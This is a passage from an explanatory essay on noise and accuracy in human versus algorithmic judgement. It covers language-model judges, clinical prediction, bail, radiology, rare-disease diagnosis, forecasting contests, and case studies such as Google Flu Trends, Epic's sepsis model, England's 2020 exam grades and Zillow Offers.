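| Neither | 60 | 6 | 54 | 54 |

Both models are right about 79 of the 100. But Model A rates a defendant with a previous missed court date and no pending charge as a bad risk, while Model B rates the same defendant as a good one. The admissions experiment mentioned earlier used two models that disagreed in this way.

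The example also shows why the COMPAS result may sound worse than it is. Half the defendants in each of the middle groups missed court, so the data support a risk estimate of 50%, which would give the court more information than either prediction does. Cooper and colleagues compare yes-or-no predictions, so if the cut-off is 50%, they count estimates of 49% and 51% for the same person as a complete disagreement. But a court must eventually detain or release each defendant, and small changes in the model can affect the outcome for people close to any cut-off.

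Models can agree on a wrong answer, as they can when they rely on the same shortcut, but disagreement among them is a useful warning of error. In a dataset on people's incomes, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate close to 40% among the people the models disagreed about most, compared with 17% overall for individual models. Some systems therefore decline to decide when their models disagree.

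An organisation can avoid this kind of variation by not fitting weights. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues recommend choosing six to eight facts with an obvious link to the outcome and giving them equal weight. They report that such rules are often about as accurate as fitted models. The result does not depend on a training sample, though two committees might choose different facts.

### Language models as judges

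A language model can give different answers to the same question even without retraining, because it usually produces each word by drawing at random from the probable ones. Language models read free text, as human judges do, and developers often use them to decide which of two answers to a question is better, mostly to evaluate other AI systems. This task is very different from predicting a defendant's behaviour, but researchers can use it to run noise audits on machines cheaply and on a large scale.

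Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older, small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair, though the two models' medians were only 4% and 6%. The figure reached 56% on the least stable question, and could exceed 50% because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan used only 29 tasks, deliberately chose ones with closely matched answers, and varied the order of the answers, so these figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use.

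The randomness comes partly from a setting called temperature. At zero, a model should always choose the most probable next word and so give the same answer every time. In practice, small differences in how a provider's computers do the calculations can still change the answer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated questions at temperature zero, one model changed its verdict on about 21% of items and another on about 7.5%.

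Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested newer models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They sent each original question twice and counted how often the verdict changed.

| Model | Changed on varied user questions | Changed on maths and science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o (older) | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0% | 1.1% |
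| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.3% | 0.8% |

On the varied questions, two of the five newer models were about twice as inconsistent as the older ones. The comparison is inexact because users cannot set the temperature on three of the newer models, but it gives no sign that newer models are generally more consistent.

Newer models have improved much more at ignoring the order of the answers. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, the older models changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than when the same comparison was repeated. None of the newer models changed more than 6 extra. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that 21 models differed widely in the spring of 2026 in how much position affected their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either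 position, while the small Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time.

Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable models in the study, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1 across repeated runs, but it kept making the same mistake. A model's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its answers are right.

Many models showed larger order effects on harder questions. Among 16 models that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on a standard benchmark to 17% on a harder one. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most accurate, were more stable on the harder questions. The result suggests that consistency on routine material is a poor guide to consistency elsewhere, although hard questions are not necessarily unusual ones.

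### Changes in wording

Real files contain typing errors, odd phrasing and facts in no particular order. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, compared the effect of repeating a question with that of making changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or reordering. The table gives their results for comparisons between two answers to questions that required a web search. The ranges cover two sets of rewritten material.

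| Model | Verdicts changed on repetition | Verdicts changed after harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, looks the most consistent when the same question is repeated but the least consistent when the wording changes. On a different task, scoring conversations from 1 to 10, it was the most stable model under both repetition and rewording. But it was also the worst at detecting answers that Hassell and colleagues had deliberately damaged, so a model can be stable because it misses differences that matter.

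Random errors in a text can also push a model's judgements in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four models whether each of 3,822 passages linked a stereotype to one person, to another or to neither. They then added a realistic number of typing errors. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, changed 10.7% of its verdicts and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, changed 4.0%, while the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-12B changed 1.7% and 1.2%. Llama moved from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and in the other direction only twice, so the random typing errors had produced a statistical bias towards finding stereotypes. GPT-5.4's changes were nearly balanced, at 30 and 24.

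Newer or larger models are less sensitive to order and spelling. A preference for longer answers has also nearly disappeared. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 models. Lukassen and colleagues, however, found that all five of their newer models now mark down a good answer padded with redundant words, which may be reasonable. But the newer models reacted as strongly as the older ones to emotional tone and invented citations.

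Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the varied questions, which is close to the consistency Kahneman expects from an algorithm. But when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model of this kind fell from 99% accuracy to 42%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole fall.

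### Shared errors and scattered ones

Noise and a consistent error can do the same average harm but distribute it very differently. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's recruiter wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, all ten will reject this person with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers instead use the same model, and it wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, then one in five qualified applicants will be rejected by every employer. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, but most applicants still have a better chance of finding one who disagrees with the rest.

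An organisation can also reduce noise by averaging several judgements. Averaging nine independent judges divides noise² by nine, and so cuts noise to a third, but leaves any bias the judges share. Asking one language model nine times reduces only the variation between runs. Using different models may also help less than expected. Lukassen and colleagues found that their two kinds of model tended to change their verdicts on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.95 between the effects of individual questions on each kind.

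Developers can correct a shared error for everyone at once, as the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm began to do by changing what it predicted. Inconsistent reviewers correct it only for some people. If a formula overstates the risk of 100 similar defendants and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing, about 50 defendants will get the right decision, depending on who reads the file. Review then reduces the total error but brings back the noise the formula had removed.

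## Accuracy comparisons in ordinary and rare cases

Most studies that compare people with formulas report one average for all their cases. Formulas usually do better on that average, but in medicine their lead is small or absent. A newer and much smaller group of studies reports rare cases separately, and in several of these the algorithm does better than the experts on the rare cases too.

### The average result

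The sociologist Ernest Burgess made one of the first comparisons in the 1920s, working with the parole board in Illinois. He scored each prisoner on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, giving one point for each favourable fact. Recht reports that one of 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

In 1928 Burgess compared this score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The psychiatrists sorted the men into likely parole violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. The score had no uncertain category and predicted success for every man with at least ten points.

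| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation | Could leave cases undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Yes |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Yes |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% | No |

The score matched or beat both psychiatrists in each column, even though the psychiatrists could set aside the men they were unsure about, which should have made their remaining predictions easier. But neither the psychiatrists nor the score identified violators well. About half of the score's predictions of failure were wrong.

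Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In their strictest sample, of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. By Recht's count, 52% of those comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% (about five comparisons) favoured the clinician.

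Grove and Meehl, who discussed the same 136 studies in 1996, found no subject or profession in which clinicians tended to do better than the formula. They attributed the few studies in which clinicians did better to chance and to clinicians having more information than the formula. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found that the result varied with the amount of information available to each side. But more information did not always help. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, where many of them would expect to notice the special fact that a formula misses.

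Doctors do better in these comparisons than psychologists and parole officers. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' forecasts of how patients would fare with those of statistical models. Such studies usually measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 comparisons, the models did significantly better in 31 and the doctors in 35, while 58 showed no significant difference.

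The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration, so a doctor may know which of two patients is sicker but overestimate the risk for both. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, so the near-tie between doctors and models is provisional. The doctors may have benefited from seeing the patients in person, as in the two medical studies that Dawes and colleagues discussed.

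### Bail and the missing outcomes

Courts have far more cases than most of these studies, but their records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 550,000 defendants who came before judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then simulated letting the model choose whom to release. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

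The gap arises because courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release, which computer scientists call the selective-labels problem. The simplest response is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. That assumption favours the model if judges had good reasons for detention that nobody recorded. Suppose a defendant with a clean record told the judge that he would never come back. The model would release him, and the simulation would count his release as a success because it assumes he would return.

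Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by using differences between judges. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and use the model to pick the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 7 of those 10 missed court, detaining them would have left 80 people free and 11 missed court dates, three fewer than the strict judge had at the same release rate.

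The method works well for ordinary defendants but provides little information about unusual ones. The test excludes the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained, and the judge may have detained some of them because of a fact that only the judge knew. Their exclusion also helps the model. In effect, the test compares a strict judge's decisions with a lenient judge's decisions that the model has made stricter, so it does not show how the model would handle those 10 people on its own.

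In the study's one result about extreme cases, judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated as riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. The judges mistakenly treated many of these defendants as ordinary, although anyone could see from their files that they were unusual.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

Radiology offers a more direct test because it covers both common and very rare diseases. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz argued in 2019 that AI would not soon replace radiologists because they know the "long tail" of diseases, which are each uncommon but together affect many patients. According to this argument, people can learn from a few examples, while a model needs thousands.

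Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who read an average of 46 chest X-rays each from a set of 324. They estimated the probability of 79 findings for each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with two models. CheXpert had learned to predict 12 findings from X-rays labelled for each finding. CheXzero had learned from 377,000 X-rays and their accompanying written reports, so it could predict any finding a report might describe.

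No definitive test exists for most of the rare findings, so the researchers used the average opinion of a panel of chest specialists as their standard. They scored each reader by concordance, the probability that the reader ranks two patients in the same order as the panel, with a tie counting as half. If the panel gives three patients risks of 60%, 20% and 5%, and a radiologist says 50%, 10% and 10%, the radiologist orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties on the third. The concordance is 2.5/3, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

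Radiologists averaged 0.58 over the 79 findings and CheXzero 0.67. CheXpert scored 0.72 on its 12 findings but did not cover the other 67. If each of those is given a score of 0.5, its average drops below 0.54. CheXpert was also much weaker on the rarest of its 12 findings than on the others, as expected from Langlotz's argument about models that depend on labelled examples. CheXzero's accuracy depended less on how common a finding was, and it beat the radiologists on the rare, medium and common findings among those 12. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that models like CheXzero had overtaken radiologists even in the long tail of rare findings.

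That conclusion needs a large reservation because, for 45 of the 79 findings, the panel did not think any patient was more likely than not to have the condition. On those findings, concordance measures whether a reader agrees with the panel about which of several patients who probably don't have the condition is slightly more likely to have it. Ties make this worse, because a radiologist who sensibly enters 0% for every patient scores 0.5, the same as a guesser, while a model that produces a slightly different number for each image has no ties. Some of the gap may come from this difference in how people and software report small risks. Agarwal and colleagues also measured how far each reader's probability was from the panel's, and some of their conclusions changed. However, they consider that measure misleading for rare diseases because the panel's probabilities barely vary.

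Newer models still have uneven results on rare findings. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.914 for the best of four rare categories on a public chest X-ray test, but 0.561, little better than guessing, for infiltration. The suggested reason is that infiltration looks like other conditions, such as pneumonia. If that is right, more examples might not help much, and a radiologist would face the same ambiguity. The test did not include radiologists, so it does not show whether a person would do better.

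### Rare diseases and the doctor's experience

A disease that is rare in a doctor's experience can appear many times in a model's training data. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 100,000 and that a doctor sees 50,000 different patients in a career. The doctor has about a 61% chance of never seeing a case, whereas a database of 10 million patients would contain about 100 cases. Doctors can also read about diseases they have never seen, but a language model has been trained on far more case reports than any doctor could read.

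*RareLens* (2026) describes a language-model system for rare diseases. The researchers tested it on 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without, and asked physicians to assess the same patients. The first task was to flag possible rare diseases. The later tasks were to name the disease, choose a treatment and predict the course of the illness.

| Patients with rare diseases | Model alone | Physicians alone |
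|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged as possibly rare | 78.4% | 36.9% |
| Still correct after the first diagnosis | 52.3% | 7.0% |
| Correct at every stage | 21.3% | 0.8% |

The physicians were right at every stage for about three of the 371 patients (about 1%), and the model for about 79 (about 21%). Physicians who had the model's help were right at every stage in 10.0% of cases. The model was more accurate than the physicians but still not reliable, since it was wrong at some stage in nearly four out of five cases.

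At the alert stage, accuracy over all 1,287 patients was between 76.4% and 82.9% for every group, so this measure alone would not have shown that the model caught many more of the rare diseases. The model must therefore have made more mistakes on the other patients. The published figures imply that it raised a false alarm for between 15% and 24% of patients without a rare disease, compared with at most 8% for the unaided physicians. Whether the extra alerts are worth having depends on whether a false alarm leads to a blood test or to surgery.

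A model's success with rare diseases depends largely on how much of the patient's record it receives. Older diagnostic software works from a coded list of symptoms. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes RaDaR, a model that its developers tested on three outside collections of patients, first with the full clinical notes and then with only the coded symptoms.

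| Collection | Full notes | Coded symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| PUMCH | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| XHCMU | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| XJH | 84.1% | 55.6% |

Accuracy fell by between 28 and 44 percentage points. The developers' review of individual cases suggested that the coding had introduced errors and dropped details important for the diagnosis. This is a modern version of Meehl's broken leg, because somebody had written down the decisive fact but the software had no field for it. A language model that reads the notes can use such facts, provided somebody wrote them down, which removes one of the advantages that people had over a formula like the Public Safety Assessment.

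The tests have usually removed that remaining advantage. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians worked from the same standardised records as the AI system and could not look anything up, examine the patient or ask another question. This follows Meehl's rules, but a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally order a test, search the literature or phone a specialist. A study of this kind cannot show how much those steps would add.

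It also had only 110 cases from 12 diseases, or about nine per disease. If a clinician's true accuracy on one of those diseases is 50%, the standard error with nine cases is about 17 percentage points. Pooling the diseases gives a steadier figure but can hide differences between them, as the results in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) show. The system in that paper answered only the tenth of its cases in which its first choice of disease was furthest ahead of its second. It was right in 81.0% of those 478 cases, which covered 94 diseases, but a single disease accounted for 13% of the cases. When the researchers averaged the accuracy for each disease, so that every disease counted equally, the figure fell to 64.6% (95% confidence interval 54.7% to 73.5%). This lower figure is more relevant to a patient with one of the least common diseases, although a hospital would want to know the overall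 figure.

Patients also enter these collections only after someone has made a diagnosis, which is another form of selective labels. If doctors recognise the typical presentation of a rare disease but miss unusual ones, the missed cases will be absent from the test or mislabelled in it, and neither the model's score nor the physicians' will reflect performance on them.

### Forecasting new events

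Questions about world events are harder to prepare for, because each is at least partly new. Tesla's past deliveries are some guide to how many cars it will deliver next quarter, but there is no similar record for predicting whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public by a certain date. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked both questions in a contest in early 2026. The contest compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The professionals' forecasts are hidden from the bots.

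For a yes-or-no question, the comparison takes the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the outcome 40% and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots score −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
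| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a lead of 0.26 points for the professionals. The lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the contest gives no reason to think that either team was better, but it doesn't establish that they were equal. The lead and p-value together imply a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true lead could be 5 points in either direction. The change since 2025 is much clearer, because a gap of 20 points is well outside that margin.

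Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in the spring contest, but the average was close to even because many of the bots' wins were larger. Under this scoring rule, a large win means that one team gave the actual outcome a much higher probability than the other did. The professionals were therefore slightly better most of the time and occasionally much worse. If people were better at spotting exceptions, we would expect the opposite pattern. With 99 questions, this result may be due to chance, and nobody has checked whether the questions behind the bots' large wins were especially unusual.

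Four of the ten individual professionals still finished above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. An AI won a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster's essay in Telling the Future, calls such contests exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests.

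A third comparison, ForecastBench, separates questions that a computer generates from regular data series from questions on prediction markets, which are more often about one-off events. As one might expect, people kept their lead longer on the market questions, but only slightly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests, on the data questions in May, and that one system now ranked above them on the market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Market questions also come with a current price, which reflects traders' judgement, so a system can do well by staying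 close to it.

The author of the essay in Telling the Future, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks bots have progressed because their research makes up for judgement that is still generally worse than a person's. For one question, Preseen's program retrieved election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The program therefore had decisive facts that most of its human competitors probably lacked. Machines have the information advantage when the relevant facts are in public documents that nobody has time to read, and people have it only when the facts are in a courtroom or at a bedside.

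### Exceptions that no test includes

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as make predictions, meet more everyday exceptions. Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Still Need Human Judgment*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that correctly finds that a refund request is too late but overlooks a promise a colleague made in an earlier conversation. The example is plausible, but Smith gives no figures for how often agents or employees make such mistakes. An employee who had not read the earlier conversation would also refuse the refund. A useful test would be to give agents and employees the same routine tasks, add a complication to some, and compare how much each group's accuracy fell.

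Such a test would need many more unusual cases than most studies have. If a person is right in 80% of unusual cases and a machine in 70%, researchers would need about 290 unusual cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the standard significance level, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same cases. If unusual cases make up 1% of the total, researchers would have to collect about 29,000 cases. They can save effort by seeking out unusual cases, as the studies of rare diseases did, but they must then decide in advance what counts as unusual.

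These comparisons leave out exceptions that nobody anticipated. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study could report 79 findings, and neither they nor the software got credit for noticing anything else. Forecasting contests score only the questions their organisers thought to ask, and the medical tests included only rare diseases that already had names. People may be better than machines at noticing that something is wrong when it fits no existing category, but none of these comparisons tested this.

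## Case reports: deployed systems that failed in unusual conditions

When a deployed system fails badly, investigators, courts or researchers often work out why. Their reports can show that mechanisms such as overfitting or distribution shift do harm outside the laboratory. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody investigates a forecast that turned out well. They also seldom show whether a person would have done better, but people supervised or could adjust each of the systems below, so we can examine what those people did.

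### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures and built its model from the 45 that matched best.

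Google had only 1,152 data points to match 50 million searches against. If none of the searches had anything to do with flu and the data points were independent, the best match would have a correlation of only about 0.16, too weak to be mistaken for a useful predictor of flu. But flu is seasonal, so neighbouring weeks have similar flu levels and the data points are not independent. If they held only as much information as 20 independent points, the best of 50 million unrelated searches would reach a correlation of about 0.9.

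Google's engineers saw signs of this in searches about high school basketball, which matched the flu figures well because both peak in winter. They removed the obvious coincidences by hand but kept the method that had produced them.

In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, started a pandemic outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed the first wave. That September Google built a new version using data from the pandemic, and it tracked the second wave better (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

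The new version then failed in ordinary flu seasons. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 were more than double the CDC's figure. It also put that winter's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google had also changed its search engine, which began suggesting related searches in 2011 and offering possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever in 2012. If these features prompted extra searches, Google itself caused the distribution shift. Outsiders could not determine whether they did, because the company never published its 45 search terms.

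A simple projection from the CDC's own figures, usually two weeks old, would have been more accurate than Google's estimates, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points compared with 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each Google estimate using the official and Google figures from the previous three weeks. This cut the squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13.

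An epidemiologist who had heard about the new virus in 2009 had decisive information that the model lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Correcting the later errors did not require such information. They were in the same direction for two years, and a routine weekly comparison with the official figures would have removed most of the worst ones. Google recalibrated the model after each public failure and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

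### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies of more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. The outside results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

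*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, among 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, the model would catch 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

Distribution shift may explain part of the gap, but the model also had design faults. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's alerts only repeated the doctor's own suspicion. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, Wong and other researchers found that the model flagged 843 of 2,552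 patients with sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For the fourth column of the table, the researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

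| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC, new version | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The AUC was lowest in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large referral hospitals. These hospitals treat more complicated patients, who often develop sepsis later in their stay. The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before staff had blood count results. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so doctors had to recognise these cases without the model.

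The new version sometimes flagged sepsis before doctors noticed it, typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, depending on the health system. However, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so their study omits cases that everyone missed, as do the tests on rare diseases.

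With the new version, staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The clearest human failure was that hospitals had earlier installed such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A levels, which most university applicants take at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to give each pupil the grade they would probably have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual (2020) reports that the teachers' grades were too generous to use directly, because they would have raised the share of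 A*s, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

Ofqual therefore used a formula to predict how many pupils at each school would get each grade. For a given grade, the share of pupils reaching it or a higher one was

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of pupils who reached that grade at the school in earlier years, q is the share expected to reach it this year given the pupils' results in earlier exams, and p is the same figure for the school's previous pupils. The proportion of pupils whose earlier results are available is r, so the adjustment shrinks if some are missing. In an example from Ofqual's full report, c is 6.7% for an A*, r is 0.89, q is 6.5% and p is 5.2%, so P is 7.9%. With 35 pupils, the three at the top of the teachers' ranking get an A*. The same calculation predicts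 that 96.9% will pass, so the pupil ranked last fails.

The unusual case was a strong pupil at a school with weak past results. Suppose nobody at a school has ever got an A* in physics, and this year's 30 pupils include one whose earlier results suggest a 45% chance of one. If the others have no chance, q is 1.5%. With the same r, P is about 1.3%, or 0.4 of a pupil, so the formula awards no A*s unless a final adjustment to national grade boundaries happens to produce one. The teacher may know that this pupil is exceptional but can only rank them first, which doesn't show how far ahead of the others they are.

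Improving schools had a similar problem. Ofqual left trends in a school's results out of the formula because, according to its factsheet, few schools had trends steady enough to predict from. That reason was sound on average, but it did not help pupils at the few schools that were improving steadily.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because their past results were too thin to support a prediction. It measured size by H, a type of average that stays low if either the current class or the past data are small:

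H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

H is the harmonic mean of the current number of pupils (n₁) and the number in the past data (n₂). If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, they got the formula's grades. In between, Ofqual mixed the two. For example, a class of 8 with 24 pupils in the past data has an H of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

Ofqual had considered a smoother rule that gave the teachers' grades a weight of 6/(H + 6), which would still have been 17% when H was 30. This resembles pulling a small group's rate towards the average, except that it pulls the formula's prediction towards the teachers' grades. Ofqual rejected the rule because it wanted to base grades in larger classes on statistical evidence alone, so that pupils would not gain from having a more generous teacher.

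Ofqual's chosen rule let generous teacher grades raise results in small classes. When Ofqual simulated teachers grading 30% of pupils one grade too high, the share of A*s in classical Greek rose by 12.8 percentage points. Critics objected that the rule favoured private schools, where small classes are more common.

Nobody can measure the formula's error in 2020, because the pupils never sat the exams. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, leaving out the smallest entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Pupils take more than 700,000 A levels in a normal year, so the other 3.6%, which differed by two or more grades, would be roughly 26,000 grades.

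On 17 August, days after pupils received their A-level results, the government dropped the formula and used teachers' grades instead (notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Pupils kept the formula's grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Giving pupils the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's grade protects them from underestimates but makes overestimates more common. Suppose each source is right half the time, one grade too high a quarter of the time and one grade too low a quarter of the time, and that their errors are independent. The higher grade is then too low for 6% of pupils and too high for 44%. The government may have been right to prefer that to thousands of unexplained downgrades, but its decision does not show that teachers predicted the exceptional pupils' grades more accurately.

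### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018, planning to renovate and quickly resell them at a profit. It had to predict each house's sale price several months ahead. On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which had risen very fast during the pandemic. The company wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose up to $265 million more in the next quarter.

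Investors who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised its offers, so this may not be the plain case of distribution shift it appears to be. According to their allegations, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), a pricing expert would normally adjust the algorithm's estimate for a house, and other models would predict how long it would take to sell and how its value would change. In early 2021 Zillow was missing its targets for buying houses and had concluded that its models underestimated the rise in prices, so it started "Project Ketchup", in which managers added a further amount to offers. These additions averaged 4% to 8% across all its markets between about June and August. In a 2024 order, which Zillow Group (2026) attached to an appeal, the same court put the additions at up to 7% and said that purchases more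 than doubled in a single quarter.

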